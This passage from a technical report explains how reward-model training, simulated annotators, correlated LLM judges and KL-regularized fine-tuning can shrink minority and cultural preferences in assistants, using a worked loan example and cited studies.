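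Zhang, Chen and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same small assistant, then tested the assistants on tasks about different cultures. The reward models' scores on the CARB benchmark explained more than 60 percent of the variation in the results, while their scores on M-RewardBench, a general test translated into many languages, explained less than 10 percent. So a reward model can judge well in several languages without making an assistant better at questions of culture, which suggests that reading a language and knowing a culture are separate abilities.

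The researchers also found that most reward models relied on spurious cues. Wording patterns and explicit cultural labels influenced their scores more than the cultural content did. On the loan question, an answer that opened with "In our culture" but recommended a signed agreement might score higher than one that followed the custom without naming it. This also makes the probes above harder to interpret, because if adding a sentence about the custom changes the annotator's label, the country's name in that sentence may have caused the change. A developer could check by adding an equally long sentence that names the same country but describes an unrelated custom.

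As a remedy, Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained LLM judges to write out criteria rooted in the local culture before choosing. They report that this reduced the influence of the cues and made the judges more accurate.

CARB is limited as a test of minority preferences because it allows only one correct answer per question, even when the question comes from an opinion poll on which a country is divided. A reward model that gave its highest score to the answer chosen by a 30 percent minority would be marked wrong.

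### Five countries and 21 language models

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compared what people want from chatbots with what chatbots write. The survey company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a funny wedding toast or advice on public speaking, with four possible answers to each.

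For most requests, the answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, equality and participation. Two answers leaned toward opposite ends of the dimension, one was balanced, and one was Llama 3.3's default answer. Traditional and survival answers scored 0, balanced answers 0.5, and secular-rational and self-expression answers 1. A person's position on each dimension was the average score of the answers they chose, excluding default answers.

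In all five countries, people's positions clustered around the middle, but many leaned clearly toward each combination of values. The 21 language models answered the same requests in English, and an LLM judge placed their answers on the same scale. Nearly all the answers were both secular-rational and self-expressive. To measure the overlap, the researchers took the lowest score that any model had on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. These people made up 41 percent of the total. The other 59 percent were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than every model tested.

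The judge that placed the models' answers agreed with the researchers' labels 80 to 91 percent of the time, so its errors are unlikely to account for such a large gap. The models dated from around early 2025 and may differ from current ones. In Hindi, some models moved toward traditional and survival values.

### When no answer represents the minority

The similarity of the models' answers affects training data as well as users. The answers that raters compare usually come from independent draws from one or more models. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four answers this way, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30 percent contained a survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature did not reliably help. Jiang and colleagues also found that different models gave similar answers to their open-ended requests.

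Suppose 4 percent of a model's answers to the loan question recommend a gift without paperwork. Four independent draws include at least one such answer only about 15 percent of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). In the other 85 percent, the raters who prefer B must choose among four versions of A. They may pick the shortest or the kindest, and the dataset will record a preference about length or tone. Recruiting more of these raters doesn't help in those cases, because they can't choose B either.

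Llama could write traditional answers, though, when the researchers asked for them. This points to the taste failure in the table above: the model knows the other values but seldom produces them unprompted. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used that knowledge in what they call negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. It works like this:

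1. The developer sends the request to one model once, instead of several times.
2. The instruction asks for four responses that "represent diverse values", with a marker to separate them. It doesn't name any particular values.
3. The model writes all four in one reply. It can see its first answer as it writes the second, so it tends to move away from what it has already written.
4. The developer splits the reply at the markers and shows the four answers to a rater, who picks one.

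With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose from 30 to 53 percent.

To test whether negatively correlated answers help training, the researchers built three datasets with the same requests from PRISM but different answers. The first used independent answers from Llama, the second used PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated answers from Llama, which was asked to vary them. A GPT-4o judge labeled every pair according to one chosen value, such as "traditional". The researchers then trained two Llama models with four methods, including DPO, and had the same judge compare each result with the original model. With independent answers, the fine-tuned models beat the original about half the time, which means they had learned almost nothing. With negatively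 correlated answers, they won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Varied answers from one model were far more useful here than independent answers from 21 models.

This is strong evidence that the choice of answers limits what a model can learn from a preference dataset. It is weaker evidence about people, because the experiment used no human preferences. A judge with a single fixed value replaced the raters and then graded the outcome. Real datasets include raters who disagree. If the loan question offered both answers and 100 raters split seventy to thirty, a standard reward model would still learn a gap of 0.85 in favor of the majority's answer. Varied answers let the thirty express their preference, but they don't change how the reward model combines preferences. The range of values also depends on the model that generates the answers, and a view absent from its training text will stay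 absent from the four answers.

### The raters behind PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM was the most diverse public preference dataset when the researchers ran these experiments. Its 1,500 raters came from 75 countries and wrote their own prompts, often about contested values. But only about 1 percent of its comparisons are in a language other than English, and it has subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity only for British and American raters. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to collect a larger dataset, Community Alignment, from raters in the same five countries as their survey.

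| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with balanced subsets | 2 (473 people) | 5 (2,215 people) |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

The last row matters most for minority preferences. PRISM has one rater per prompt, so a developer can't tell when a label differs from what other people would choose. On the shared prompts in Community Alignment, a developer can see how a group of raters divided. In the first turn of each conversation, raters saw three varied answers and one default answer from Llama, so they could still choose the default. They also explained their choice for 44 percent of the comparisons.

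### Several acceptable answers and one winner

When raters must pick one answer, the data always contain a winner, even if most people would have accepted two or three. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Malaysia, where a simple question can have several defensible answers. For example, the country's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

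The researchers drew topics from Malaysian online discussions and wrote prompts about matters such as religion, language and work. Three language models each wrote one answer to every prompt. Twenty people from different ethnic and regional groups judged the answers, with three people to a prompt. They marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a reason, rather than choosing the best one.

For 85 of the 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority of the three judges. A dataset that kept only the most accepted answer would have discarded the others. In 44 prompts, two or more answers tied for most accepted, so an arbitrary rule decided the winner. A majority accepted the answer in position C for 73 prompts, but it won only 14.

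One of the discarded answers was about whether a private company should use Malay. The winning answer gave practical business advice, but two of three people also accepted an answer about the tension between the national language and office habits. Keeping only one winner per prompt would have removed that answer from training.

The 79 percent figure mostly reflects how readily people accepted answers, so it is weaker evidence about local perspectives than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65 percent. If each person had a 65 percent chance of accepting any answer, regardless of its content, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Under the stricter rule that all three people accept an answer, 21.5 percent of prompts had several such answers, against about 18 percent expected by chance. The written reasons are better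 evidence that the answers reflected different views.

Chua and colleagues also didn't measure minority preference, because they counted only answers that at least two of three people accepted. Their format would still add useful information to the loan question, because the ordinary preference label is the same whether most of the thirty accept A or find it insulting. If 90 of the 100 raters find both answers acceptable, training the assistant to give A does the thirty little harm, but if the thirty find A insulting, it does them considerable harm.

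### Divided countries and small panels

A country is a crude unit for comparing people with models. In the five-country survey, the distributions of values looked similar across countries, and most of the variation was within each country. The models also differed from many Americans, so "Western bias" is an imprecise name for the gap. Country may matter more for questions about religion or family than for the survey's mostly practical requests, since Inglehart and Welzel found large differences between countries in answers about God, abortion and national pride.

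The African results also show why national averages mislead. The judges were much more reliable for the Luo than for the Kikuyu, though both groups live in Kenya. In Malaysia, a 2024 youth survey cited by Chua and colleagues found 49 percent in favor of privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and indigenous groups) and 48 percent in favor of equal treatment. Support for the privileges was 73 percent among Malay respondents, while 65 percent of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. No single label could represent "the Malaysian view" on that question, and prompting a model with a Malaysian persona to give one encourages it to make one up. A fairer test of a simulated annotator is whether its labels cover the range of local views in roughly the right proportions.

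Small groups of raters are a more serious problem. The African story study had about four raters per community, aged 18 to 44 and recruited through personal and professional networks. They first practiced on 20 stories and discussed their differences, which may have brought their judgments closer together. Older people might have scored the stories differently. A panel of four will often include nobody from a sizable minority, a problem shared by MultiPref, which used four raters per pair. These ratings can therefore show that a judge departs from a community's typical view, but not which views the community holds.

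Disagreement among raters weakens some findings more than others. The Xichangana raters agreed poorly with one another (0.33), so a judge can't be expected to reproduce their ordering of the stories closely. But their average scores varied little from story to story, and nearly all were low. Their disagreement was about which inadequate story was worse, so it doesn't account for judges scoring the stories 35 to 45 points higher.

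Larger panels would help, and the shared prompts in Community Alignment are a start. With ten raters, a 30 percent minority will typically make up between 15 and 45 percent of the panel, and about 3 percent of the time the panel will include none of its members. Ten raters are enough to separate many divided questions from unanimous ones, but measuring the size of the minority on a particular question takes more.

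## A simulator's certainty mistaken for human agreement in reward models

Suppose a simulated annotator compares the two answers to the loan question and puts 98 percent of its probability on A, the written agreement. The developer stores 0.98 as the label. Anyone who later trains on that label could take it to mean that 98 of 100 people prefer A, when 70 do.

A probability like this can measure two things:

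- Agreement is the share of people who prefer A. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, define it as the probability that a rater drawn at random from a stated population prefers one answer to the other. For the loan question it is 0.70.
- Certainty is how strongly one judge favors A. A developer can read it from the probability the model gives to the letter "A", ask the model to state its confidence, or count how often the model picks A over many runs.

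A judge's certainty that most people prefer an answer can differ from the share who prefer it, even when the judge is right. Someone might start with no idea how people divide over the loan question, then see 30 votes, 21 of them for A. They could be about 98 percent sure that most people prefer A, but their best estimate of the share who do would be only about 69 percent. More votes with the same split would push the certainty toward 100 percent and leave the estimated share near 70 percent.

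Li and colleagues point out that developers usually train judge models on one verdict per pair, which rewards a model for settling on the most common choice. A judge that gives A a 98 percent probability may therefore be naming the majority's answer, as it was trained to do. The error comes later, when a reward model is trained as if 98 percent of people preferred A.

### The reward gap from 70, 98 and 100 labels

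If a share f of the labels for a pair favors A, the Bradley-Terry fit sets the reward gap at

d = log(f / (1 − f))

Nothing else about the labels enters the formula, including who gave them.

| Source of 100 labels | Labels for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, divided as on the loan question | 70 | 0.85 |
| 100 people who nearly all agree | 98 | 3.89 |
| One simulated annotator, asked 100 times, that picks A 98% of the time | 98 | 3.89 |
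| One simulated annotator that always picks A | 100 | grows without limit |

The two middle rows are identical as training data. A reward model fitted to the simulated labels predicts that two of the hundred raters dissent, when thirty do, and its larger reward gap pushes the assistant more strongly toward A.

In practice, something such as a penalty on large rewards stops the gap from growing forever. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards, the always-A annotator produces a gap of about 3.9 when λ is 0.01 and about 5.8 when λ is 0.001. The gap from the seventy-thirty split hardly changes (0.83 and 0.85). When the simulated labels are unanimous, the size of the gap therefore depends on a setting the developer chose for numerical reasons.

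The order of the answers can change as well as the distance between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but doesn't reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity. It gives the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of these customers prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

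They proved that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs. We can apply this to the loan question by adding answers C (lend the money and ask for no paper) and D (refuse). Suppose the seventy rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the thirty rank them B, C, D, A because they find a demand for paperwork worse than a refusal.

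| Answer | Borda count from the 100 raters | Borda count from an annotator that always picks the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| A, written agreement | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| B, gift without paperwork | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| C, loan without paperwork | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| D, refusal | 0.10 | 0 |

The people's labels give B the highest reward, and the simulated labels give it to A. It is debatable which result is better, since seventy people put A first. But the thirty raters' strong dislike of A affected only the result from the people's labels.

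### Why soft labels don't repair this

A developer can store the simulated annotator's token probabilities as a soft label instead of recording one winner, as Bai and colleagues did, so that a 60-40 lean isn't recorded as 100-0. In the Bradley-Terry formula, though, the soft label replaces f. A soft label of 0.98 gives a gap of 3.89, the same as a hundred verdicts of which 98 favor A. Soft labels remove sampling noise, but they still measure the simulator's certainty rather than human agreement.

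Adjusting the probabilities afterward helps only on average. One standard method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds behind every probability by the same constant. A constant of 4.6 would turn 0.98 into 0.70, which is right for the loan question, but it would make the same change on a question where 98 of 100 people agree. Any correction based only on the judge's certainty, including Bai and colleagues' limit of 40 to 60 percent, must treat these two questions alike.

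Li and colleagues measured how far several kinds of certainty are from a target share. They collected ten votes on each of 1,000 pairs of answers and compared the share of votes for one answer with the probability a judge model assigned to it.

| Source of the probability | Squared error, Gemma-2-9B | Squared error, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Stated confidence | 0.126 | 0.182 |
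| Share of 30 repeated verdicts | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Token probabilities after temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Judge retrained to predict the share | 0.076 | 0.089 |

A squared error of 0.116 corresponds to a typical miss of 34 percentage points, and 0.178 to one of 42. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of a share, but this can account for at most 0.025 of the squared error. The larger problem is that Gemini 2.5 Flash, not people, cast all ten votes on each pair, each time with a randomly chosen persona. The experiment therefore shows that one model's certainty poorly predicts the spread of another model's simulated opinions. It doesn't measure how far that certainty is from agreement among real raters.

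*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains why it isn't enough to meet the weaker requirement that the judge be less certain wherever people are more divided.

 

If a share p of people choose A, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 whether p is 0.8 or 0.2. A judge that gives A a 20 percent probability when 80 percent of people prefer it would match their variance exactly while favoring the answer most people rejected. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* therefore compares the distributions as well.

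### More simulated labels are not more people

A developer who distrusts one judge's certainty can add judges. How much this helps depends on how independent they are. The scatter part of Amin and colleagues' error formula gives the number of independent labels that n labels with correlation ρ are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose labels correlate at 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent judges (10/8.2). A thousand such judges count as just under 1.25, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

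Measured correlations are lower than 0.8, but still high enough to make a large panel equivalent to a few independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using items that 100 people had already labeled. The models' errors, meaning verdicts that differed from the majority label, correlated at 0.39. The nine were therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and adding similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the nine-model figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Having the models reason first lowered it to 1.94. On 1,000 preference pairs, it was 1.99.

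Even unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, but on about 9 percent of those they contradicted the majority of the hundred people. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same accuracy would be unanimously wrong on only about 0.02 percent.

Using a variety of judges helps less than one might expect. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labeling products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt, though neither helped much. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different companies.

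More accurate judges can also be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels on the same 400 preference pairs from RewardBench. Five small open models were right 66 percent of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.20. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three counted as 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the same three models were right 71 percent of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.60.

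Ignoring this correlation makes weak evidence look strong. When ten judges each vote on 100 pairs, a statistical test can treat the votes as 1,000 separate observations or treat each pair as one. On one category of RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79 percent of resampled panels when they treated each vote as a separate observation, and in 52 percent when they treated each pair as one.

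These studies all count a departure from the reference label as an error, so on the loan question a label of B would be an error by definition. They measure how many independent attempts a panel makes at finding the accepted answer, not how well the panel represents a population. Human labels are not fully independent by this measure either. Kohli estimates that ten of them count as four to six independent ones, because people tend to depart from the majority on the same difficult items. The estimate uses labels drawn at random from the pooled human results, not the labels of ten particular people.

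The effective number also measures scatter but not bias, and Bradley-Terry training adds to the problem by weighting every record equally. If a developer adds 900 labels from judges that pick A 98 percent of the time to the hundred human labels, 952 of the 1,000 records favor A and the reward gap rises from 0.85 to about 3.0, although no new person has expressed a preference.

### Can a reward model find the contested pairs?

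In principle, a single-score reward model trained on every rater's label could still reveal disagreement, because it should score two responses closer together when raters were divided than when they were unanimous. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their study of diverging preferences. They trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with the raters' labels merged and once with each rater's label as a separate example. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

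To flag contested pairs, meaning those where raters significantly preferred opposite answers, they ranked the pairs by reward gap and treated a small gap as a sign of disagreement. They scored the ranking by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Reward model | AUROC, MultiPref | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
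|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 70B (public, single score) | 0.400 | – |
| Skywork 27B (public, single score) | 0.494 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Regression on 1–5 scores, merged | – | 0.488 |
| Regression on 1–5 scores, all | – | 0.481 |
| Mean and variance, earlier training method | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.615 | 0.582 |
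| Five-way classification | – | 0.648 |

Every single-score model did slightly worse than guessing, so the gaps on contested pairs were, if anything, a little larger than on agreed ones. The regression model trained on merged scores put the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed, 1.34 when they significantly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called a tie.

Training on all the labels didn't help, which complicates the simple arithmetic of the loan question. On MultiPref, it lowered the average probability that the Bradley-Terry model gave to its preferred answer from 0.79 to 0.67 on agreed pairs and from 0.66 to 0.58 on ties. The model became less decisive in general, rather than specifically where people disagreed.

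A small reward gap can also arise either because two answers are nearly identical or because people have strong but opposing preferences between them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that Bradley-Terry training can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each answer instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this as a way to detect hidden context. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They reported that the model identified where the two goals conflicted.

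Zhang and colleagues trained two versions. The mean-and-variance model treats the reward of each answer as a normal distribution. The difference between the rewards of A and B is then also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and standard deviation

√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Here ρ is raters' tendency to judge similar answers alike, which the researchers estimated from the share of raters who called a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a significant preference for A, with matching ranges for B. The area under the curve over each range is the predicted share of raters giving that label. Training brings these predicted shares as close as possible to the real ones.

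The spread can be measured because the labels record how strongly raters prefer an answer. If the difference on the loan question has mean 0.52 and standard deviation 1, it is above zero 70 percent of the time, about 34 percent of raters would call a tie, and only 2 percent would significantly prefer B. A mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 4 also put 70 percent above zero, but about 9 percent would call a tie, 56 percent would significantly prefer A and 18 percent would significantly prefer B. A dataset that records only the winner can't distinguish the first population, which is mostly lukewarm, from the second, which is deeply divided.

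Fang and colleagues proved this limit in general. If labels record only which answer won, multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes none of the predicted choices. That may help explain why the earlier training method, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, did worse. That method also picked the preferred answer less accurately (53 and 57 percent) than the single-score models, while Zhang and colleagues' method matched them at 66 and 68 percent.

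As a remedy, Fang and colleagues propose labeling each answer by whether it clears a low and a high threshold of quality. The two probabilities determine a mean and a standard deviation. With thresholds at −1 and 1, an answer that clears them 84 and 16 percent of the time has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while one that clears them 60 and 40 percent of the time has the same mean and a standard deviation of about 4. In their experiments, however, the threshold labels came from a public reward model or from DeepSeek judges, which supplied one overall score per answer. Those labels don't record disagreement between people, so that information has to come from the preference labels used alongside them in training.

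The classification model is simpler. It predicts what share of raters will give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and is again trained to bring those shares close to the real ones. To measure disagreement, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. The product is 0.21 if the model predicts that 70% of raters will give an answer a 5 and 30% will give it a 1, and zero if it predicts that everyone will give it a 3.

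This model reached the highest AUROC, 0.648, which is still modest. It ranks a contested pair above an agreed one about 65% of the time, so a developer who used it to filter training data would miss many contested pairs and flag many agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues correctly argue that it is cheaper than paying several raters for every pair, but it first needs a dataset in which several raters judged the same answers.

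A normal distribution has only one peak. If seventy raters give answer A a 5 and thirty give it a 1, the best-fitting normal curve peaks at 3.8, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed shape with a small network that turns random noise into sample scores, so the samples can form several peaks. They report that its output had more peaks when repeated human ratings disagreed more. To train on preference pairs, they assign the preferred answer a target score of 0.5 and the rejected answer −0.5. If the seventy raters preferred answer A to another answer and the thirty rejected it, A's target would be 0.5 seventy times and −0.5 thirty times, and the network could learn both peaks. If an annotator always picks A, the target is 0.5 every time, and even this network can learn only one peak.

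### Majority voting over human labels

Labels from people often preserve minority preferences no better than simulated labels do. On the loan question, the majority label is "A", and a simulated annotator that always picks A would record the same label, so the reward model trains on the same data in both cases. Li and colleagues count majority labels among the causes of lost minority views.

Merging votes also has benefits, since it removes careless clicks. When Fang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref, it reached 75.9 percent accuracy on RewardBench with majority labels and 71.7 percent with the raters' actual vote shares. On a second benchmark, majority labels did worse (57.1 against 59.3 percent), and the model trained on them was also more often confidently wrong. A developer could reasonably choose either kind of label.

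Majority voting discards labels that people gave. A developer who keeps the separate votes, as HelpSteer2 did, can still count the thirty minority labels and train a distributional model. With a simulated annotator, those thirty labels don't exist, and rerunning it only shows again how certain the simulator is.

Human labels also preserve the split when each pair gets a single rater, as most pairs do. If people divide seventy to thirty on each of 1,000 pairs, about 300 labels will favor the minority's choice, although no single label shows that its pair was contested. If a language model labels the same pairs and picks the majority's choice 98 percent of the time, about 20 labels will favor the minority's choice.

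Li and colleagues' retrained judge shows that one label per pair can be enough to learn how raters split. The judge states a probability p that one answer is better and receives the reward 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the rater preferred that answer and 0 if not. If 70 percent of raters prefer it, stating 0.70 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.98 earns 0.71, so the judge does best by reporting the true share. Training on 50,000 pairs with one label each gave a smaller error than training on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each (0.076 against 0.097 for Gemma). The labels came from simulated personas, so this result supports the statistical method but isn't evidence about people. If the labels instead recorded only the majority's choice, or came from an annotator that always picks A, the same training would reward the judge most for stating 1.

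Developers can also permanently lose the record of human dissent if they delete the separate votes after merging them or never record them. The dataset is then no better than a simulated one for recovering disagreement. Keeping the votes takes little storage. If a dataset only ever had simulated labels, recovering a split means finding human raters and asking them, and the developer simulated raters to avoid that expense.

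## From reward to behavior: how a minority's share shrinks in training

A reward gap of 0.85 corresponds to the seventy-to-thirty split on the loan question, but how often the tuned assistant recommends a written agreement (A) or a gift without paperwork (B) also depends on the last step of the pipeline. In that step, reinforcement learning pushes the assistant toward high rewards while a penalty keeps it close to its starting model. This can cut the minority's answer from 30 percent of replies to almost none, even if every label comes from a person and the reward model fits the labels perfectly.

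### The tuned policy

A policy is the set of probabilities that an assistant gives to its possible answers. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(tuned policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned probabilities have moved from the starting ones, and the developer chooses its weight, β. A larger β keeps the assistant closer to its starting point, even when moving further would increase reward.

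With two answers, let q be the starting model's probability of A and p the tuned model's. The objective becomes

p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B − β·[p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + (r_A − r_B)/β

Training therefore adds the reward gap, divided by β, to the starting log-odds. The same derivation works for any number of answers, and the tuned probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

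If the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the tuned model's odds of giving A over B are 70 to 30, the same as the split among the raters. With the same reward model and a β of 0.1, the odds are (70/30)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1.

Before training, models rarely recommend both options equally often. In the earlier example, only 4 percent of a model's answers recommended the gift. If the rest recommend A, training at β = 1 lowers B's share from 4 percent to 1.8 percent, because the raters' preference for A adds to the model's existing tendency to recommend it.

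| B's share of the tuned assistant's replies | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' labels (70 to 30), even start | 30% | 15.5% | 0.02% |
| Raters' labels (70 to 30), 4% B at the start | 1.8% | 0.8% | 0.0009% |
| Simulated labels (98 to 2), even start | 2% | 0.04% | practically 0 |

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse, where the tuned model virtually disregards minority preferences. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if only 51 percent of people prefer it. Replacing the KL divergence in that penalty with another f-divergence doesn't remove the starting model's influence. Stopping training early reduces the bias, but the policy that training approaches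 is still biased.

Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, by generating two responses to each prompt. For most pairs, the starting model put nearly all its probability on one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is part of the cause, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. If one response has 20 extra words, each with an 80 percent chance, the shorter response is about 87 times as likely.

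The experiment compared single texts, which makes it weaker evidence about viewpoints. A model can give one text recommending a gift a tiny probability and still recommend gifts often, in thousands of wordings. The share that matters to the thirty raters is the total probability of all those wordings. Xiao and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that language models often put over 99 percent of their probability on the dominant opinion. This fits preference collapse, but labels that left the minority out could produce it too.

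### Matching the reward model's split

Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus of −log π(y), where π(y) is the tuned model's own probability of answer y, so rarer answers get a larger bonus. Averaged over the model's answers, the bonus equals the entropy of their distribution. The distribution that maximizes average reward plus this bonus is proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward, whatever the starting model was. The answers to the loan question therefore stay split 70 to 30. Xiao and colleagues prove that this is the only regularizer with this property, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one.

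The proposal to match an assistant's answers to its raters' preferences covers only prompts without a single correct answer. On the PRISM question about the South African president, an assistant that matched its raters would name Jacob Zuma as often as careless or misinformed raters chose him. Someone therefore has to separate questions of fact from questions of preference beforehand.

The method also produced unnatural text when applied directly, in one case repeating the word "thank" over and over. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and the reward model may not score them sensibly. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only where the starting model's probability exceeds a threshold, and kept the old penalty elsewhere. This makes the text fluent again, but it also restores the starting model's influence over text to which that model gives low probability, which could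 include a minority's answer.

They used KL divergence to measure the mismatch between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's, where 0 is a perfect match. They reported that the divergence fell 29 percent on Llama-2-7B with β = 1, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41 percent on OPT-1.3B with β = 0.1, from 1.16 to 0.68. Across all six combinations of model and β, the best version of the method reduced the divergence by 13 to 41 percent, which still left a large mismatch.

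No people took part in this evaluation. The researchers also divided the rewards by β before the comparison, so at β = 0.1 the target for the loan question would itself be 4,800 to 1. They argue that a trained reward model is imperfect and that dividing by β may bring it closer to people's true preferences. The matched models wrote much longer answers (254 tokens versus 108 on Llama with β = 1), and their output was usually less varied by the paper's entropy measure, even though the bonus is meant to encourage variety.

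### A minority missing from the labels

Matching can only reproduce the split in the reward model. If a simulated annotator's certainty has inflated the gap to 3.89, the matched assistant recommends A in 98 percent of its replies and B in 2 percent, even at β = 1.

Raising β to about 4.6 would restore the 70-to-30 split, but like temperature scaling, it would also flatten the split on questions where 98 of 100 people really agree. Every other regularizer has this flaw, because regularizers work only on rewards and probabilities.

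### Comparisons count votes but not needs

A minority can also lose when all its labels are present and accurate, because of how the reward model combines them. Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, and the college-admissions chatbot example from Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how this can disadvantage people with a strong need. Suppose 80 of 100 students come from high-income families and 20 from low-income ones, and the chatbot can give three answers. The values below are invented for illustration.

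| Answer | Value to each high-income student | Value to each low-income student | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice only | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| Essay advice and a paragraph on the Pell Grant | 9 | 45 | 16.2 | 0.50 |
| Pell Grant only | 5 | 50 | 14.0 | 0.20 |

Adding the paragraph on the grant lowers the answer's value by one point for each high-income student and raises it by 45 points for each low-income student. The mixed answer has the highest average value by a wide margin, yet the reward model ranks essay advice first because eighty students vote for it. The fitted rewards of the two answers differ by about 0.97. If the assistant is equally likely to give either answer before training and β = 0.1, then after training it gives about 16,000 replies with only essay advice for each one that adds the grant.

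Now suppose the grant matters little to the low-income students, who value the three answers at 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 45 and 50. Every student ranks the answers as before, so the labels are identical, but essay advice now has the highest average value (8.0 against 7.4 for the mixed answer). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no deterministic method can always rank answers correctly by average value from comparisons, even with unlimited data.

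The ranking agrees with average value when raters differ by the same kind of random scatter on every answer. Ordinary carelessness may come close to that, but a need that only some students have, and that affects only some answers, does not.

Asking people to rate the value of each answer, instead of comparing answers, would recover the averages. But a few people with extreme preferences, or people who exaggerate, could then decide the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn about catering to the most extreme preferences. They also point out that raters can misreport their preferences strategically when comparing answers. In the four-answer version of the loan question, honest labels give B a Borda count of 0.77 and A 0.70, so B wins. If the seventy who prefer A pretend to like B least, B drops to 0.30 and A wins.

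### Four aims for one divided question

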